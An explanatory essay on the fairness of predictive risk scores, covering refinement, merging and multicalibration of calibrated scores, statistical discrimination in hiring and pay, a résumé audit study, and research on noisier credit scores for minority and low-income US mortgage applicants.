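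But the theorem describes what a lender could achieve, and not every lender will aim for it. A lender that learns more about group A and nothing new about group B has still refined its scores, because unchanged scores count as a refinement. If it only cares about profit, it may use the information to move all its loans to A. The theorem allows this because nobody has required the lender to limit the disparity. Garg and colleagues warn that even if a rule sets a minimum impact on B, the most profitable decisions may meet that minimum but benefit B less than before the refinement. They therefore stress that whoever sets the rule has to state exactly what it should protect.

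### Why refinement must hold within each group

A new score can refine the old one for the whole population and still lose all the information the lender had about group B. Suppose group A has 400 applicants and group B has 200. The old score is calibrated in each group, where half the applicants score 0.25 and the other half score 0.75.

The new score is 0.5 for everyone in B. In A, it is 0 for 150 of the 200 people who previously scored 0.25, and 1 for 150 of the 200 who previously scored 0.75. The remaining 100 members of A get 0.5, and half of them repay. The new score is calibrated in both groups.

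Of the 300 people in the two groups who used to score 0.25, half now score 0 and half score 0.5, so their average is still 0.25. The 300 who used to score 0.75 still average 0.75. The new score therefore counts as a refinement overall, but the information content has risen from 0.25 to 0.75 in A and fallen from 0.25 to 0 in B. With a cutoff of 0.7, 100 members of B could get loans under the old score, and none can under the new one.

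Checking each group separately reveals the problem, because the members of B who used to have 0.25 now average 0.5. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that developers need to know people's group membership while they build a score. If developers left it out to be fair, they could not notice this loss.

### Merging a new feature into an old score

In practice the lender often has to combine an old score with new information. DeGroot and Fienberg show that two obvious methods fail. Picking one of two forecasters at random each day doesn't give forecasts more refined than both. Averaging their forecasts can spoil the calibration. If one forecaster is always right and the other always says 0.5, the average is 0.75 on days when it is certain to rain.

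Garg and colleagues instead use an algorithm they call merge. It puts people with the same pair of scores in the same cell, then gives each cell a new score equal to the share of its members who have the outcome. The new score refines both original scores.

Suppose the lender finds a yes/no feature for members of B, such as whether they have always paid their rent on time. The answer is yes for people whose true risk is 0.4 or 0.8 and no for those whose true risk is 0.2 or 0.6. Alone, this feature gives a score of 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no, with an information content of only 0.04. Merging it with the old score produces four cells.

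| Old score | Feature | People | Repay | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | yes | 25 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | no | 25 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | yes | 25 | 20 | 0.8 |

The lender now has everyone's true risk, and the information content in B has risen from 0.16 to 0.20, the same as in A.

The lender can calculate a minimum for this gain before merging by using the refinement distance, which measures how far the old score is from agreeing with the new one. For each value of the new score, the lender finds the absolute difference between that value and the average old score of the people who have it, then averages these differences over everyone. Here the people who answered yes have an average old score of 0.5 and a new score, based on the feature, of 0.6. Those who answered no also have an average old score of 0.5, but their new score is 0.4, so the distance is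 0.1. Garg and colleagues prove that merging raises the information content by at least 4 × the distance squared, which is 0.04 here.

B gains exactly this minimum because merging moves everyone's score by the same amount, 0.1 up for yes and 0.1 down for no. When the changes vary in size, the gain can be much larger. DeGroot's two experts have a refinement distance of about 0.19, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.14, but merging their predictions raises the information content from 0.25 to 1.

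Information content can't exceed 1, so a lender can make only a limited number of large gains. If every merge has a distance of at least 0.1, there can be at most 25 merges.

Garg and colleagues suggest that a regulator could look for discrimination by merging group membership into a score and checking whether the score changes much. This would detect a lender that consistently underestimates B, but not the lender in our examples. That lender's scores are already calibrated in each group, so merging in group membership wouldn't change them. To detect that lender, the regulator would need a feature that distinguishes members of B from each other.

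### Refining scores without outcome data

Merging requires records of who repaid in each cell. In *Refinement as a Service*, Tang and Zhang (2026) ask when such outcome records are unnecessary. In one of their examples, two platforms predict whether web users of three equally common types will click on an ad. One platform predicts 0.3 for types 1 and 2 and 0.7 for type 3, while the other predicts 0.1 for type 1 and 0.6 for types 2 and 3. Both are calibrated, so types 1 and 2 have an average click probability of 0.3 and type 1 has a click probability of 0.1, which means type 2's must be 0.5. The platforms can therefore work out each type's click probability from their combined predictions, without any click data.

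This doesn't work for the lender and its new feature. Tang and Zhang give an example with the same numbers (four types of user, with one score of 0.3 or 0.7 and another of 0.4 or 0.6) in which no refinement is possible. The two scores determine the average risk in each half of B and for each answer to the yes/no question, but not the risk in each of the four cells. In the order of the table above, the risks could be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 would fit equally well. With the second set, the feature wouldn't help the lender tell apart people in the upper half of B. The lender can only find out which set is right by seeing who repays.

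Even when the scores contain enough information, extracting it can be hard. Tang and Zhang give an efficient method for two sources. They prove that with an arbitrary number of sources, the problem is NP-hard if people of the same type must always receive the same score, so probably no method is fast in every case. The problem becomes tractable if the scores can be partly random, but a lender might struggle to explain to applicants why identical files got different scores.

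Organisations that have outcome data can combine their knowledge without sharing their raw data. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026) describes protocols by Collina and colleagues in which two parties with different data about the same people take turns making and revising predictions.

### How much data it takes

Merging works only if each cell contains enough people to estimate its repayment rate. Garg and colleagues assume that scores are rounded to steps of size α and that every cell holds at least a share γ of the population. Estimating all the rates to within half a step then requires a random sample of roughly 1/(γα²) people, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, because a cell needs about 1/α² people for a reliable estimate and the lender has to sample about 1/γ people to find one who belongs to it.

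For the four equal cells in B and steps of 0.1, the formula gives 400 people. If B makes up a tenth of all applicants and the lender samples from everyone, each cell's share falls to 0.025 and the number rises to 4,000. The 100 people in the example would be too few in real life, because in a cell of 25 people with a true risk of 0.8, the observed repayment rate typically differs from the true value by about 0.08, nearly as much as the 0.1 that the feature contributes.

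The sample also has to be random, but lenders normally see outcomes only for people who got a loan. A lender with a cutoff of 0.75 never lends to B, so it never learns which members of B would have repaid. It could make some experimental loans, but Garg and colleagues point out that these may harm the group by raising its default rate.

### Multicalibration

Merging separately within A and B assumes that we know which groups need protection. *Multicalibration* is for cases where we don't, or where the groups overlap. It comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) and requires a score to be calibrated in every group in a large collection. Garg and colleagues observe that, for each group in the collection, a multicalibrated score refines the crude score that gives members their group's base rate and everyone else the base rate among non-members.

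How much multicalibration helps depends on the collection of groups. If the collection contains only A and B, a lender that gives everyone in B a score of 0.5 already satisfies the requirement. Suppose the collection contains four overlapping groups within B: people who answered yes, people who answered no, people with an old score of 0.7, and people with an old score of 0.3. The only fixed scores calibrated in all four are the true risks, so multicalibration gives the same result as merging.

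The 2017 paper also recommends including groups defined by an existing score to keep predictions accurate. The new score's error is then about the same as the old one's, or lower. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) likewise notes that multicalibration over a rich collection of groups keeps losses low.

A rich collection of groups requires more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how much more, up to logarithmic factors. Let ε be the largest calibration error we will accept in any group. With a fixed number of groups, the sample must grow in proportion to 1/ε², as it does for ordinary calibration. If the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, the sample must grow in proportion to 1/ε³, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

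The fixed case is easier because the lender can do all the merging at once, by splitting people into every combination of groups and using the average outcome in each. But this soon becomes impractical as the number of groups grows, since ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

### When better scores mean fewer loans

The lemma compares selections of the same size, but a lender with a fixed cutoff may select more or fewer people after the scores are refined. In the milder example, the refined scores give B the same results as A. Loans in B then rise from 0 to 25 with a cutoff of 0.75, but fall from 50 to 25 with a cutoff of 0.65.

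Whether the lost loans harm B depends on how much a default hurts the borrower. Under the credit-score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed, a person with a 0.6 chance of repaying loses 15 points on average by taking a loan. But 15 of the 25 people who are now refused would have repaid, and they may consider the refusal a harm. Garg and colleagues also mention research on groups that hide information about their members to get more of them selected. B would have a motive to do this at a cutoff of 0.65.

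A lender can satisfy a rule of equal selection rates by lending less to group A, so Garg and colleagues recommend setting a minimum selection rate for group B if the aim is to select more of its members.

### Lost information or inherent unpredictability

A refinement can only recover information that exists. Garg and colleagues distinguish several reasons why a score may be less informative about B. The features may be poor predictors for B's members, in which case the lender needs better features. There may be too few records from B to learn from, in which case the lender needs more data. Or the developers may have tuned the model to do well on the population as a whole, so that it fits the larger group well and the smaller one poorly. They can then retrain it with B in mind, without collecting anything new. Finally, B's outcomes may really depend more on chance, and then some disparity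 may be unavoidable.

In the milder example, the merged score shows that the old score was not the best possible one for B. B might still be inherently less predictable than A, because A's scores might have room for improvement too. If another feature showed that every member of A was certain either to repay or to default, A would again be more predictable than B.

A failed merge is even less conclusive. If the repayment rates in the four cells had matched the old scores, the lender would have learned that this feature adds nothing to its predictions, but another feature could still improve them.

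## Hiring and pay when one group's credentials say less

Employers face much the same problem as lenders, except that they predict a matter of degree (how productive someone will be) rather than a yes-or-no outcome (whether someone will repay). Economists have studied this problem in hiring since the 1970s. An employer can't observe an applicant's skill directly and has to estimate it from a test, a CV or an interview. If these are a less accurate guide to skill in one group, two equally skilled groups can fare differently even though the employer dislikes neither. This is a form of statistical discrimination, as distinct from "taste-based" discrimination, where employers act on dislike.

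*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) compares the employer to a traveller in a strange town who never eats at the hotel, because he expects its food to be worse and thinks checking is not worth the trouble. Its main cases are about employers who believe that one group is less qualified on average or more varied in its abilities. It considers test scores that are less reliable for Black applicants only in a short "further case" at the end. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) focuses on this case, partly because the SAT had proved a less reliable guide to Black students' college grades. Unfamiliarity with a group may also make judgments of its members less reliable. In *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022), interviewers judge candidates more precisely when they know the candidates' group better.

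### A weighted average of the signal and the group mean

Let q be a person's skill and a the average skill in their group. The employer sees a signal y = q + u, where u is random error that averages zero and is unrelated to skill. Both q and u follow normal distributions. The employer starts from the group mean and moves some fraction w of the way towards the signal:

estimate = a + w(y − a) = (1 − w)a + wy.

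The error in this estimate is (1 − w)(q − a) − wu. Since skill and noise are unrelated, the average squared error is

(1 − w)² × Var(q) + w² × Var(u).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u)).

The weight w is also the share of the variance in skill that the signal explains. When the signal has no noise, w is 1 and the employer relies on the signal alone. As noise increases, w falls toward 0 and the employer's estimate of each applicant's skill moves toward the group mean.

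The variance of the estimates is w² × Var(y) = w × Var(q). A noisier signal lowers w, so the group's estimates fall closer to its mean, though their average stays correct. People with an estimate of v have an average skill of v, which is the equivalent of calibration. The average squared error is (1 − w) × Var(q), which is the equivalent of information loss.

### The same skills, but different chances of a job

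Suppose skill has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the signal explains 80% of the variance in skill for A and 40% for B. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √0.8, or 0.89, in A and √0.4, or 0.63, in B. A cutoff of 1 is therefore 1.12 standard deviations above the mean of A's estimates and 1.58 above the mean of B's.

| Hiring cutoff | Share truly above it, each group | Share hired, A | Share hired, B |
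|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 13.2% | 5.7% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 94.3% |

As with the borrowers, a strict cutoff hurts the group that is harder to predict, and a lenient one helps it. With a cutoff of 1, a member of A needs a signal above 1.25 to be hired, while a member of B needs one above 2.5. Someone whose true skill is 2, well above the cutoff, has a 93% chance of being hired in A and a 34% chance in B.

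All this assumes that the employer knows how noisy each group's signal is and corrects for it. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) considers an employer who ranks people by their raw signals, either because it doesn't know how noisy they are or because it refuses to use group membership. The pattern then reverses, because noise spreads out the raw signals. If our employer hires everyone with a signal above 1, it hires 18.6% of A and 26.4% of B. Selecting this way overrepresents the noisier group when the employer takes fewer than half of its candidates, and underrepresents it when the employer takes more than half. A rule against considering group membership could therefore help B get competitive jobs, though the employer would choose less accurately.

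### When average pay differs as well

Suppose the employer hires everyone and pays them their estimated skill. Average pay is then the same in both groups, because the estimates in each group average to the group mean. Individuals still fare differently. A person with true skill q earns (1 − w)a + wq on average, so someone with a skill of 2 earns 1.6 in A and 0.8 in B, while someone with a skill of −2 earns −1.6 in A and −0.8 in B. (Negative numbers mean pay below the average.)

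Aigner and Cain don't count this as economic discrimination between groups, because B's skilled workers lose what its unskilled workers gain. They use the term only when a group's average pay is out of proportion to its average productivity. The losses and gains cancel out across the group, but they fall on different people, as with the borrowers' score gaps.

Average pay can differ between groups when employers use their estimates to decide who does which job. For example, a routine job might produce $20 an hour whoever does it, and a demanding job $20 plus $10 for each unit of skill. Competition makes employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. They give the demanding job to everyone with an estimate above 0, which is half of each group. Average pay is then $23.57 in A and $22.52 in B. B's average is lower because employers make more mistakes in choosing which of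 its members do the demanding job. If the demanding job were the only one, both groups would average $20.

Pay here is a convex function of estimated skill, flat up to 0 and rising after that. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) notes that with normally distributed signals, any such function gives the group with more accurate signals higher average pay.

*Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) gives a more general answer by applying Blackwell's theorem on comparing experiments to the model of pay in Chambers and Echenique's *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination* (2018). When employers know the true distribution of skill, no employer pays B more on average if A's signals are at least as informative as B's in Blackwell's sense. Otherwise, some employer pays B more on average. The 3/4 score and the 2/3 score from the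 lending example can't be ranked in this way, so if two equally skilled groups of workers had these as their signals, some employers would pay the first group more and others would pay the second group more.

The same reasoning applies if the employer has to interview applicants to see their signals and keeps the extra output. In the example with two jobs, an interview raises expected output by $3.57 an hour for a member of A and by $2.52 for a member of B. If interviews cost the equivalent of $3 an hour, the employer interviews only members of A.

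However, applicants may try to improve their signals. In the model in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), the group with noisier signals has lower approval rates and average payoffs, as in the older theory. But its members also behave less strategically, so an employer that can choose where to seek applications may prefer to recruit from that group.

#### Risk aversion and minimum wages

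Aigner and Cain offer two other explanations for a gap in average pay. One is that employers dislike uncertainty and pay less to people whose skill is harder to estimate. If an employer deducts k times the remaining variance, a worker earns

estimate − k × (1 − w) × Var(q).

In our example the remaining variance is 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B. With k = 0.5, everyone in A loses 0.1 and everyone in B loses 0.3, so B's average pay is 0.2 lower than A's.

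Aigner and Cain doubted that this explained much of the pay gap between Black and white workers, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30% for the same years of schooling. Large firms can absorb the risk of a few bad hires, and the employers who mind risk least would compete for underpaid workers. A large penalty would also make it profitable to develop better tests for the group. In the model, B's members also earn more than A's at low enough signals (below −0.5 in our example), but Aigner and Cain knew of no data that showed this.

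Their other explanation is a floor on hiring, such as a minimum wage, that stops employers from hiring anyone with a low estimate. Members of B at the bottom, whom noise would otherwise have helped, then get no job. With a floor of 1 in our example, recruits from A earn 1.45 on average and those from B earn 1.27. Their average skill differs by the same amount, so someone comparing only the recruits might wrongly conclude that the employer had set a lower standard for B. Aigner and Cain thought this model more relevant to college admissions than to the labour market.

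### When employers are wrong about the group

So far we have assumed that the employer knows each group's average skill. Aigner and Cain defended this assumption by arguing that competition would drive out employers who persistently misjudged a group. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026) drop it in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, citing evidence that users of the question-and-answer site StackExchange misjudged the abilities of women and men. In the terms used for risk scores, an employer who misjudges a group's average skill makes miscalibrated estimates.

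In the simplest example, a skilled worker produces 1 and an unskilled worker produces 0, there is only one job, and employers pay workers what they expect them to produce. Suppose half the group is skilled but employers believe that 70% are. If employers can't tell the workers apart, they pay everyone 0.7. If they learn who is skilled, they pay half the workers 1 and the other half 0. Average pay then falls to 0.5 because employers no longer overestimate how many of the group are skilled.

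A group can therefore earn less than another even if employers know more about its members and think more highly of it. Suppose half of a second group is also skilled, and employers believe that 90% of it is but can see exactly who is skilled. Its average pay is 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the first group, which employers also overrate but whose members they know nothing about.

When there is more than one job, information also lets employers match people to work that suits them. In a second example, Escudé and colleagues add an easier job, in which a skilled worker produces 0.75 and an unskilled one 0.25. At first employers can't tell workers apart at all, and then they learn everyone's skill.

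| | Underrated group | Overrated group |
|---|---|---|
| True share of skilled workers | 75% | 25% |
| Share employers believe are skilled | 25% | 75% |
| Average pay before | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Change from correcting the belief | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Change from better job assignment | +0.1875 | +0.1875 |
| Average pay after | 0.8125 | 0.4375 |

Escudé and colleagues prove that the effect of any increase in information on a group's average pay can be split into the effect of better job assignment and the effect of correcting employers' beliefs. Better job assignment never lowers average pay. Correcting beliefs can't lower it for an underrated group or raise it for an overrated one, and has no effect if employers were already right. More information therefore can't lower the average pay of an underrated group, but it can lower that of an overrated one.

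The result about beliefs also requires that more skilled workers be more productive in every job and that higher signals indicate higher skill. Suppose workers have a skill of 0, 1 or 2, and pay equals expected skill. The true shares are 10%, 30% and 60%, so the average skill is 1.5. Employers believe the shares are 25%, 25% and 50%, so they underrate the group and pay everyone 1.25. They then learn only which workers have a skill of exactly 1. They pay those workers 1 and everyone else 1.33, and average pay falls to 1.23.

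### Better information can widen a pay gap

Escudé and colleagues test the intuitive idea that prejudice about a group matters less as employers learn more about individuals. In their example, two groups differ only in how employers regard them. Half the workers in each group are skilled, but employers believe that 75% of the favoured group are skilled and 25% of the other. An ordinary job produces 1 with a skilled worker and 0 with an unskilled one, and a high-stakes job produces 4 with a skilled worker and loses 4 with an unskilled one. Employers see a good or bad signal about each worker. Its accuracy, the chance that it is right, is the same for both groups. Working through the example gives the averages below.

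| Accuracy of the signal | Average pay, favoured group | Average pay, other group | Pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 1.78 | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 1.91 | 0.32 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The gap widens between 70% and 80%. Over that range, workers in the favoured group with good signals hold the high-stakes job, where pay rises steeply as employers become more confident in them. Workers in the other group with equally good signals remain in the ordinary job because employers started with such a low opinion of them. Above 80%, they move into the high-stakes job too, and the gap closes quickly.

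Escudé and colleagues prove that extra information narrows the gap if employers overrate the favoured group and underrate the other, the information is too slight to change anyone's job, and the two conditions about skill and signals hold. If any of these conditions fails, the gap may widen. Information that comes close enough to revealing everyone's skill narrows any existing gap, but few employers have tests that good. A modest improvement in testing or CV screening could therefore increase inequality, even while it puts more people in suitable jobs.

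### A résumé audit

In a résumé audit, researchers send employers fictitious applications with randomly chosen names and qualifications, so that applicants differ only by chance. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 36,880 applications sent to 9,220 job advertisements from 4,969 US firms in 2016 and 2017. The researchers sent each advertisement four résumés from new college graduates, with names such as Colin Schneider or Darius Jackson to suggest race and gender. They recorded callbacks, which are replies expressing interest in the applicant.

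Employers called back about 15% of applicants. The table gives each group's callback rate minus that of White men, in percentage points.

| Applicants | All jobs | Management | Office and administrative support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | −2.1 | −5.1 | −1.7 |
| Black women | −1.4 | −4.6 | −2.2 |
| Hispanic men | −0.6 | −4.0 | −0.8 |
| Hispanic women | +0.4 | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| White women | −0.4 | −3.3 | +0.5 |

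In management, the gaps are statistically significant for every group except Hispanic women, with callback rates 18 to 28% lower than those of White men. In the other two columns, only the gaps for Black men and Black women are statistically significant.

Braun and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which employers judge applicants partly on verifiable facts, which are equally informative for everyone, and partly on subjective impressions, which are noisier for minority applicants. Hiring for management jobs depends more on impressions, so the overall signal for these jobs is noisier for minority applicants. The callback formula is the same as in our normal example, so when the cutoff is above the average, more noise means fewer callbacks.

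Their main test uses the randomly assigned credentials. In jobs with more routine work and less room for judgement, an internship in sales or client work raised callback rates by 4.1 percentage points more for the other applicants than for White men. For programming and data skills together, the difference was 3.7 points. The callback gap in these jobs was only about 2 points, so either credential would have closed it, though the estimates are imprecise. In jobs with more room for judgement, neither credential narrowed the gap. The contrast between the two kinds of job is less certain, because the researchers could randomise credentials but not the work a job involves. It is just significant in their main analysis (p = 0.048), but not at the usual 5% level when they allow for the limited number of occupations (p = 0.082).

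These results don't establish that noisy signals cause the gaps. Braun and colleagues say they don't try to separate discrimination based on information from discrimination based on taste. Their estimates are larger in jobs with a lot of personal contact, which customers' prejudice could also explain. Even if information is the cause, the problem may be employers' mistaken beliefs rather than noisy signals. An employer who underrates Black applicants would also learn something from a good credential, and Escudé and colleagues' result implies that an underrated group gains when such beliefs are corrected.

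The model also assumes that employers don't give less weight to less reliable impressions. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that if employers did, this would weaken or even reverse the predicted tendency for gaps to grow when employers have more room for judgement. They defend the assumption with evidence from other firms, where managers who overruled a job test hired people who left sooner.

Noisier signals, unlike dislike, should help a group when employers accept most applicants. The audit can't test this, because even in sales, the major occupation group with the most callbacks, employers called back only about a quarter of applicants. At such strict cutoffs, noisier signals, low opinions and dislike all reduce a group's chances.

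## Credit scores and thin files in the US mortgage market

US mortgage lenders rely heavily on credit scores, which private companies calculate from people's records of borrowing and repayment. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that these scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants than for others. They estimate that equally precise scores would close about half the gap in approval rates between minority and other applicants, but would barely change the gap for low-income applicants.

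### How a short credit file makes a score noisier

A credit file lists a person's loans, cards and late payments. Suppose half of all applicants are good borrowers, who fall behind on one account in ten, and half are bad borrowers, who fall behind on four in ten. The good borrowers would repay a new loan and the bad ones would default. If an applicant has had one account and never fallen behind on it, the chance that they are a good borrower is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. If they have had ten accounts and never fallen behind on any of them, the chance is 0.98.

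A lender with a cutoff of 0.75 will therefore refuse everyone who has had only one account, including those with a perfect record. Among applicants who have had ten accounts, it will lend to 74% of the good borrowers and 5% of the bad ones. Both groups have calibrated scores and the same base rate, but the information content of the scores is 0.12 with one account and 0.65 with ten.

Lenders call a credit file thin if it has few accounts or a short history. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* notes that thin files are especially hard to judge when they contain one or two blemishes. A single missed payment may reflect an unreliable borrower or a temporary setback, and a thin file has little other information to show which.

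### The gap in accuracy

Blattner and Nelson linked credit records for 50 million anonymised people to a marketing database, property deeds and public data on lenders. The credit records came from TransUnion, one of the three main US credit bureaus. They cover 2009 to 2017 and include VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. The researchers treated a mortgage lender's inquiry into someone's file as an application, and counted it as refused if no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. This gave them about 20 million accepted and 27 million refused applicants, though some of those counted as refused may have changed their minds.

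Low-income applicants were those in the bottom quarter by estimated income. The researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and put all minorities into one group.

Their main measure of accuracy is AUC ("area under the curve"), which Corbett-Davies and Goel also used for defendants in Florida. Here it is the chance that a defaulter has a lower score than a non-defaulter from the same group. VantageScore ranked such pairs correctly 86.3% of the time for non-minority applicants and 80.5% for minority applicants. The figures were 86.8% for higher-income applicants and 78.7% for low-income applicants. AUC suits this comparison because the groups default at different rates, and AUC doesn't depend directly on the base rate.

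### Refused applicants have no mortgage to repay

Lenders can observe repayment only for the people they lend to, and those people aren't typical of all applicants. Someone who got a mortgage despite a low score often had something else in their favor, such as a large down payment. A study of approved borrowers alone would therefore make applicants with low scores look less risky than they are.

Blattner and Nelson got around this by looking at applicants' other debts. Most people who can't get a mortgage still have a credit card or a car loan. The researchers counted applicants as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on a card, a car loan or a home-equity credit line within two years of applying. The accuracy figures above use this measure.

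Falling 90 days behind on other debts is a loose substitute for mortgage default. Among approved applicants, 42% of those who fell that far behind on other debts also fell behind on their mortgage, and the measure identified only 35% of those who fell behind on their mortgage. About 9% of refused applicants had no other credit, so the measure misses people who probably had some of the thinnest files.

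The gap in AUC depends heavily on the sample. When the researchers used only approved mortgages and borrowers' self-reported race and income, the gap shrank from 5.8 to 2.5 percentage points for minority borrowers but grew from 8.1 to 9.6 points for low-income borrowers.

### Poor data or poor modelling

Blattner and Nelson consider much the same explanations for the gap as Garg and colleagues: poor modelling (the law forbids using race to predict default), poor data and chance. To test the modelling explanation, they built their own scores from the credit files of 364,979 mortgage applicants, using methods that included XGBoost, a machine-learning algorithm that combines many small decision trees. They tried fitting a separate model to each group and giving both groups equal weight in a shared model. The table shows the AUC for each approach on the same test data.

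| Score | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 82.9% | 77.4% | 83.0% | 74.4% |
| XGBoost, shared model | 88.7% | 84.0% | 89.1% | 81.4% |
| XGBoost, separate models | 88.7% | 83.9% | 88.8% | 81.4% |
| XGBoost, groups weighted equally | 88.6% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 81.2% |

Training a separate model for each group, or giving the groups equal weight in training, makes almost no difference, probably because much the same facts predict default in each group, so a shared model misses little. XGBoost improves on VantageScore enough to rank minority applicants more accurately than VantageScore ranks non-minority applicants. But it also improves the ranking of non-minority applicants, so most of the accuracy gap between the groups remains.

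Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) present the findings of *Credit Scores* as evidence against this view. They trained a more powerful model on the credit files of a million US households and compared it with a conventional score. Their model placed 22% of borrowers with "subprime" scores in the safer "near prime" category. Of those borrowers, 17% later defaulted, compared with 48% of those the model also rated subprime. The model improved the ranking of young, low-income and, in most cases, minority borrowers, particularly those who did not default. Albanesi and Vamossy think this is because the model gives less weight to new accounts and the length of someone's credit history.

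The two papers conflict less than this suggests. In the table, XGBoost's advantage over VantageScore is 6.6 points for minority applicants and 5.8 for others, so there too a better algorithm helps the disadvantaged group slightly more. Greater accuracy does not necessarily improve a group's ranking, however. Albanesi and Vamossy mention a study of mortgage approvals by Fuster and colleagues in which a more flexible algorithm predicted better for every group, but Black and White Hispanic borrowers fell in the ranking relative to White and Asian borrowers.

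#### What the files contain

Blattner and Nelson tested the data explanation by comparing how VantageScore performs on different kinds of credit file. Its AUC is 72% for people with one or two accounts and 85% for people with 10 to 14. It is 82% for people with no past default and 72% for people who have been 90 days behind on payments. Minority applicants are about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have been 90 days behind.

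The researchers then sorted applicants' files into nine types by thickness, whether they included a mortgage, and how serious any past default was. Minority and low-income applicants more often have the types that are hard to predict, which accounts for 46% of the gap in AUC for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

Thin files alone explain little of this disparity. Thin files without any default make up 15% of non-minority applicants' files and 14% of minority applicants' files. The groups differ much more in thin files with a serious default, which make up 11% of non-minority applicants' files and 24% of minority applicants' files. A past default lowers a person's score and also makes their future hard to predict, because some people who have defaulted will default again and others have recovered.

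The other half of the gap is within the nine types, mostly among people who have never defaulted. Among those with thin files and no default, the AUC is 82.7% for non-minority applicants and 75.2% for minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson suspect that chance plays a larger part here, because minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes. Their evidence is only suggestive, and information missing from the files could have the same effect. They have good reason to blame the data rather than the algorithm, but can trace only about half of the gap to something visible in the files.

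### A model of the lender's decision

Less accurate scores don't necessarily lead to many wrong decisions, since lenders have other information and most applicants may fall well above or below the cutoff. To estimate the effect on approvals, Blattner and Nelson use a model much like Aigner and Cain's model of hiring. Each applicant has a creditworthiness θ, which follows a normal distribution in each group, and the chance of default falls as θ rises. The lender sees two noisy signals of θ, the credit score s₁ and a second signal s₂ that represents everything else the lender knows, such as the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

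Write µ for the group's average creditworthiness, h₀ for 1 divided by the variance of θ, and h₁ and h₂ for 1 divided by the variance of the noise in each signal. The lender's best estimate is then

estimate = (h₀µ + h₁s₁ + h₂s₂) / (h₀ + h₁ + h₂),

and it approves everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff.

Nobody sees whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it is hard to measure how much lenders know about applicants' risk. The researchers therefore compare the average approved borrower with borrowers who were only just approved. If lenders knew nothing useful, both would default equally often. The more lenders know, the riskier the borderline borrowers are relative to the average.

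To find borderline borrowers, the researchers use the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law under which regulators check at fixed intervals whether banks are lending in poorer areas. Banks make more loans in those areas shortly before a check, and the extra loans go to people they would otherwise have narrowly rejected. Borderline minority borrowers had a default rate of 6.9%, compared with 5.5% for all approved minority borrowers. For non-minority borrowers, the rates were 6.3% and 4.2%. These estimates are imprecise. The rate for borderline minority borrowers has a standard error of 2.6 points, which is larger than the gap between their rate and the rate for all approved minority borrowers.

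The model is also fitted to approval rates, average scores and how steeply default rates fall as scores rise. In the fitted model, the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, but only 1.2 times as large for low-income applicants as for higher-income ones.

### What equal precision would change

Blattner and Nelson then reduce the noise in each disadvantaged group's scores to the level in the other group, while leaving everyone's creditworthiness unchanged. In the table, a wrong refusal means refusing someone whose θ is above the cutoff, and a wrong approval means approving someone whose θ is below it.

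| | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, actual scores | 54.5% | 37.4% | 53.5% | 35.7% |
| Approved, equal precision | 54.5% | 45.4% | 53.5% | 36.5% |
| Wrong refusals, actual scores | 3.2% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| Wrong refusals, equal precision | 2.7% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| Wrong approvals, actual scores | 2.7% | 14.1% | 2.8% | 9.9% |
| Wrong approvals, equal precision | 3.2% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 5.5% |

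The approval gap for minority applicants falls from 17.1 to 9.1 points, and the gap in wrong refusals also halves. For low-income applicants, the approval gap falls only from 17.8 to 17.0 points, and wrong refusals become more common. The paper's headline figure of "approximately half" therefore holds for minority applicants but not for low-income ones, at least for approvals.

In the model's estimates, differences in creditworthiness account for 98% of the variance in non-minority applicants' score signals and 87% in minority applicants'. Equal noise would raise the minority figure to 97%. It would raise the figure for low-income applicants only from 90% to 93%, because their creditworthiness varies much less to begin with. This suggests that low-income applicants' scores have a low AUC mainly because the applicants are similar in creditworthiness, which reducing noise can't change.

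The figure for minority applicants depends on the assumption that competition keeps lenders' profits at zero. When scores become more precise, approved loans become safer, so lenders can lower their cutoff and still break even. Blattner and Nelson attribute nearly half of the increase in minority approvals to fewer wrong refusals, but lenders also make fewer wrong approvals, which reduces the total by at least as much. Approvals rise overall only because lenders lower the cutoff. If they kept it where it was and took the extra profit, decisions about minority applicants would be more accurate, but the number of approvals would not rise.

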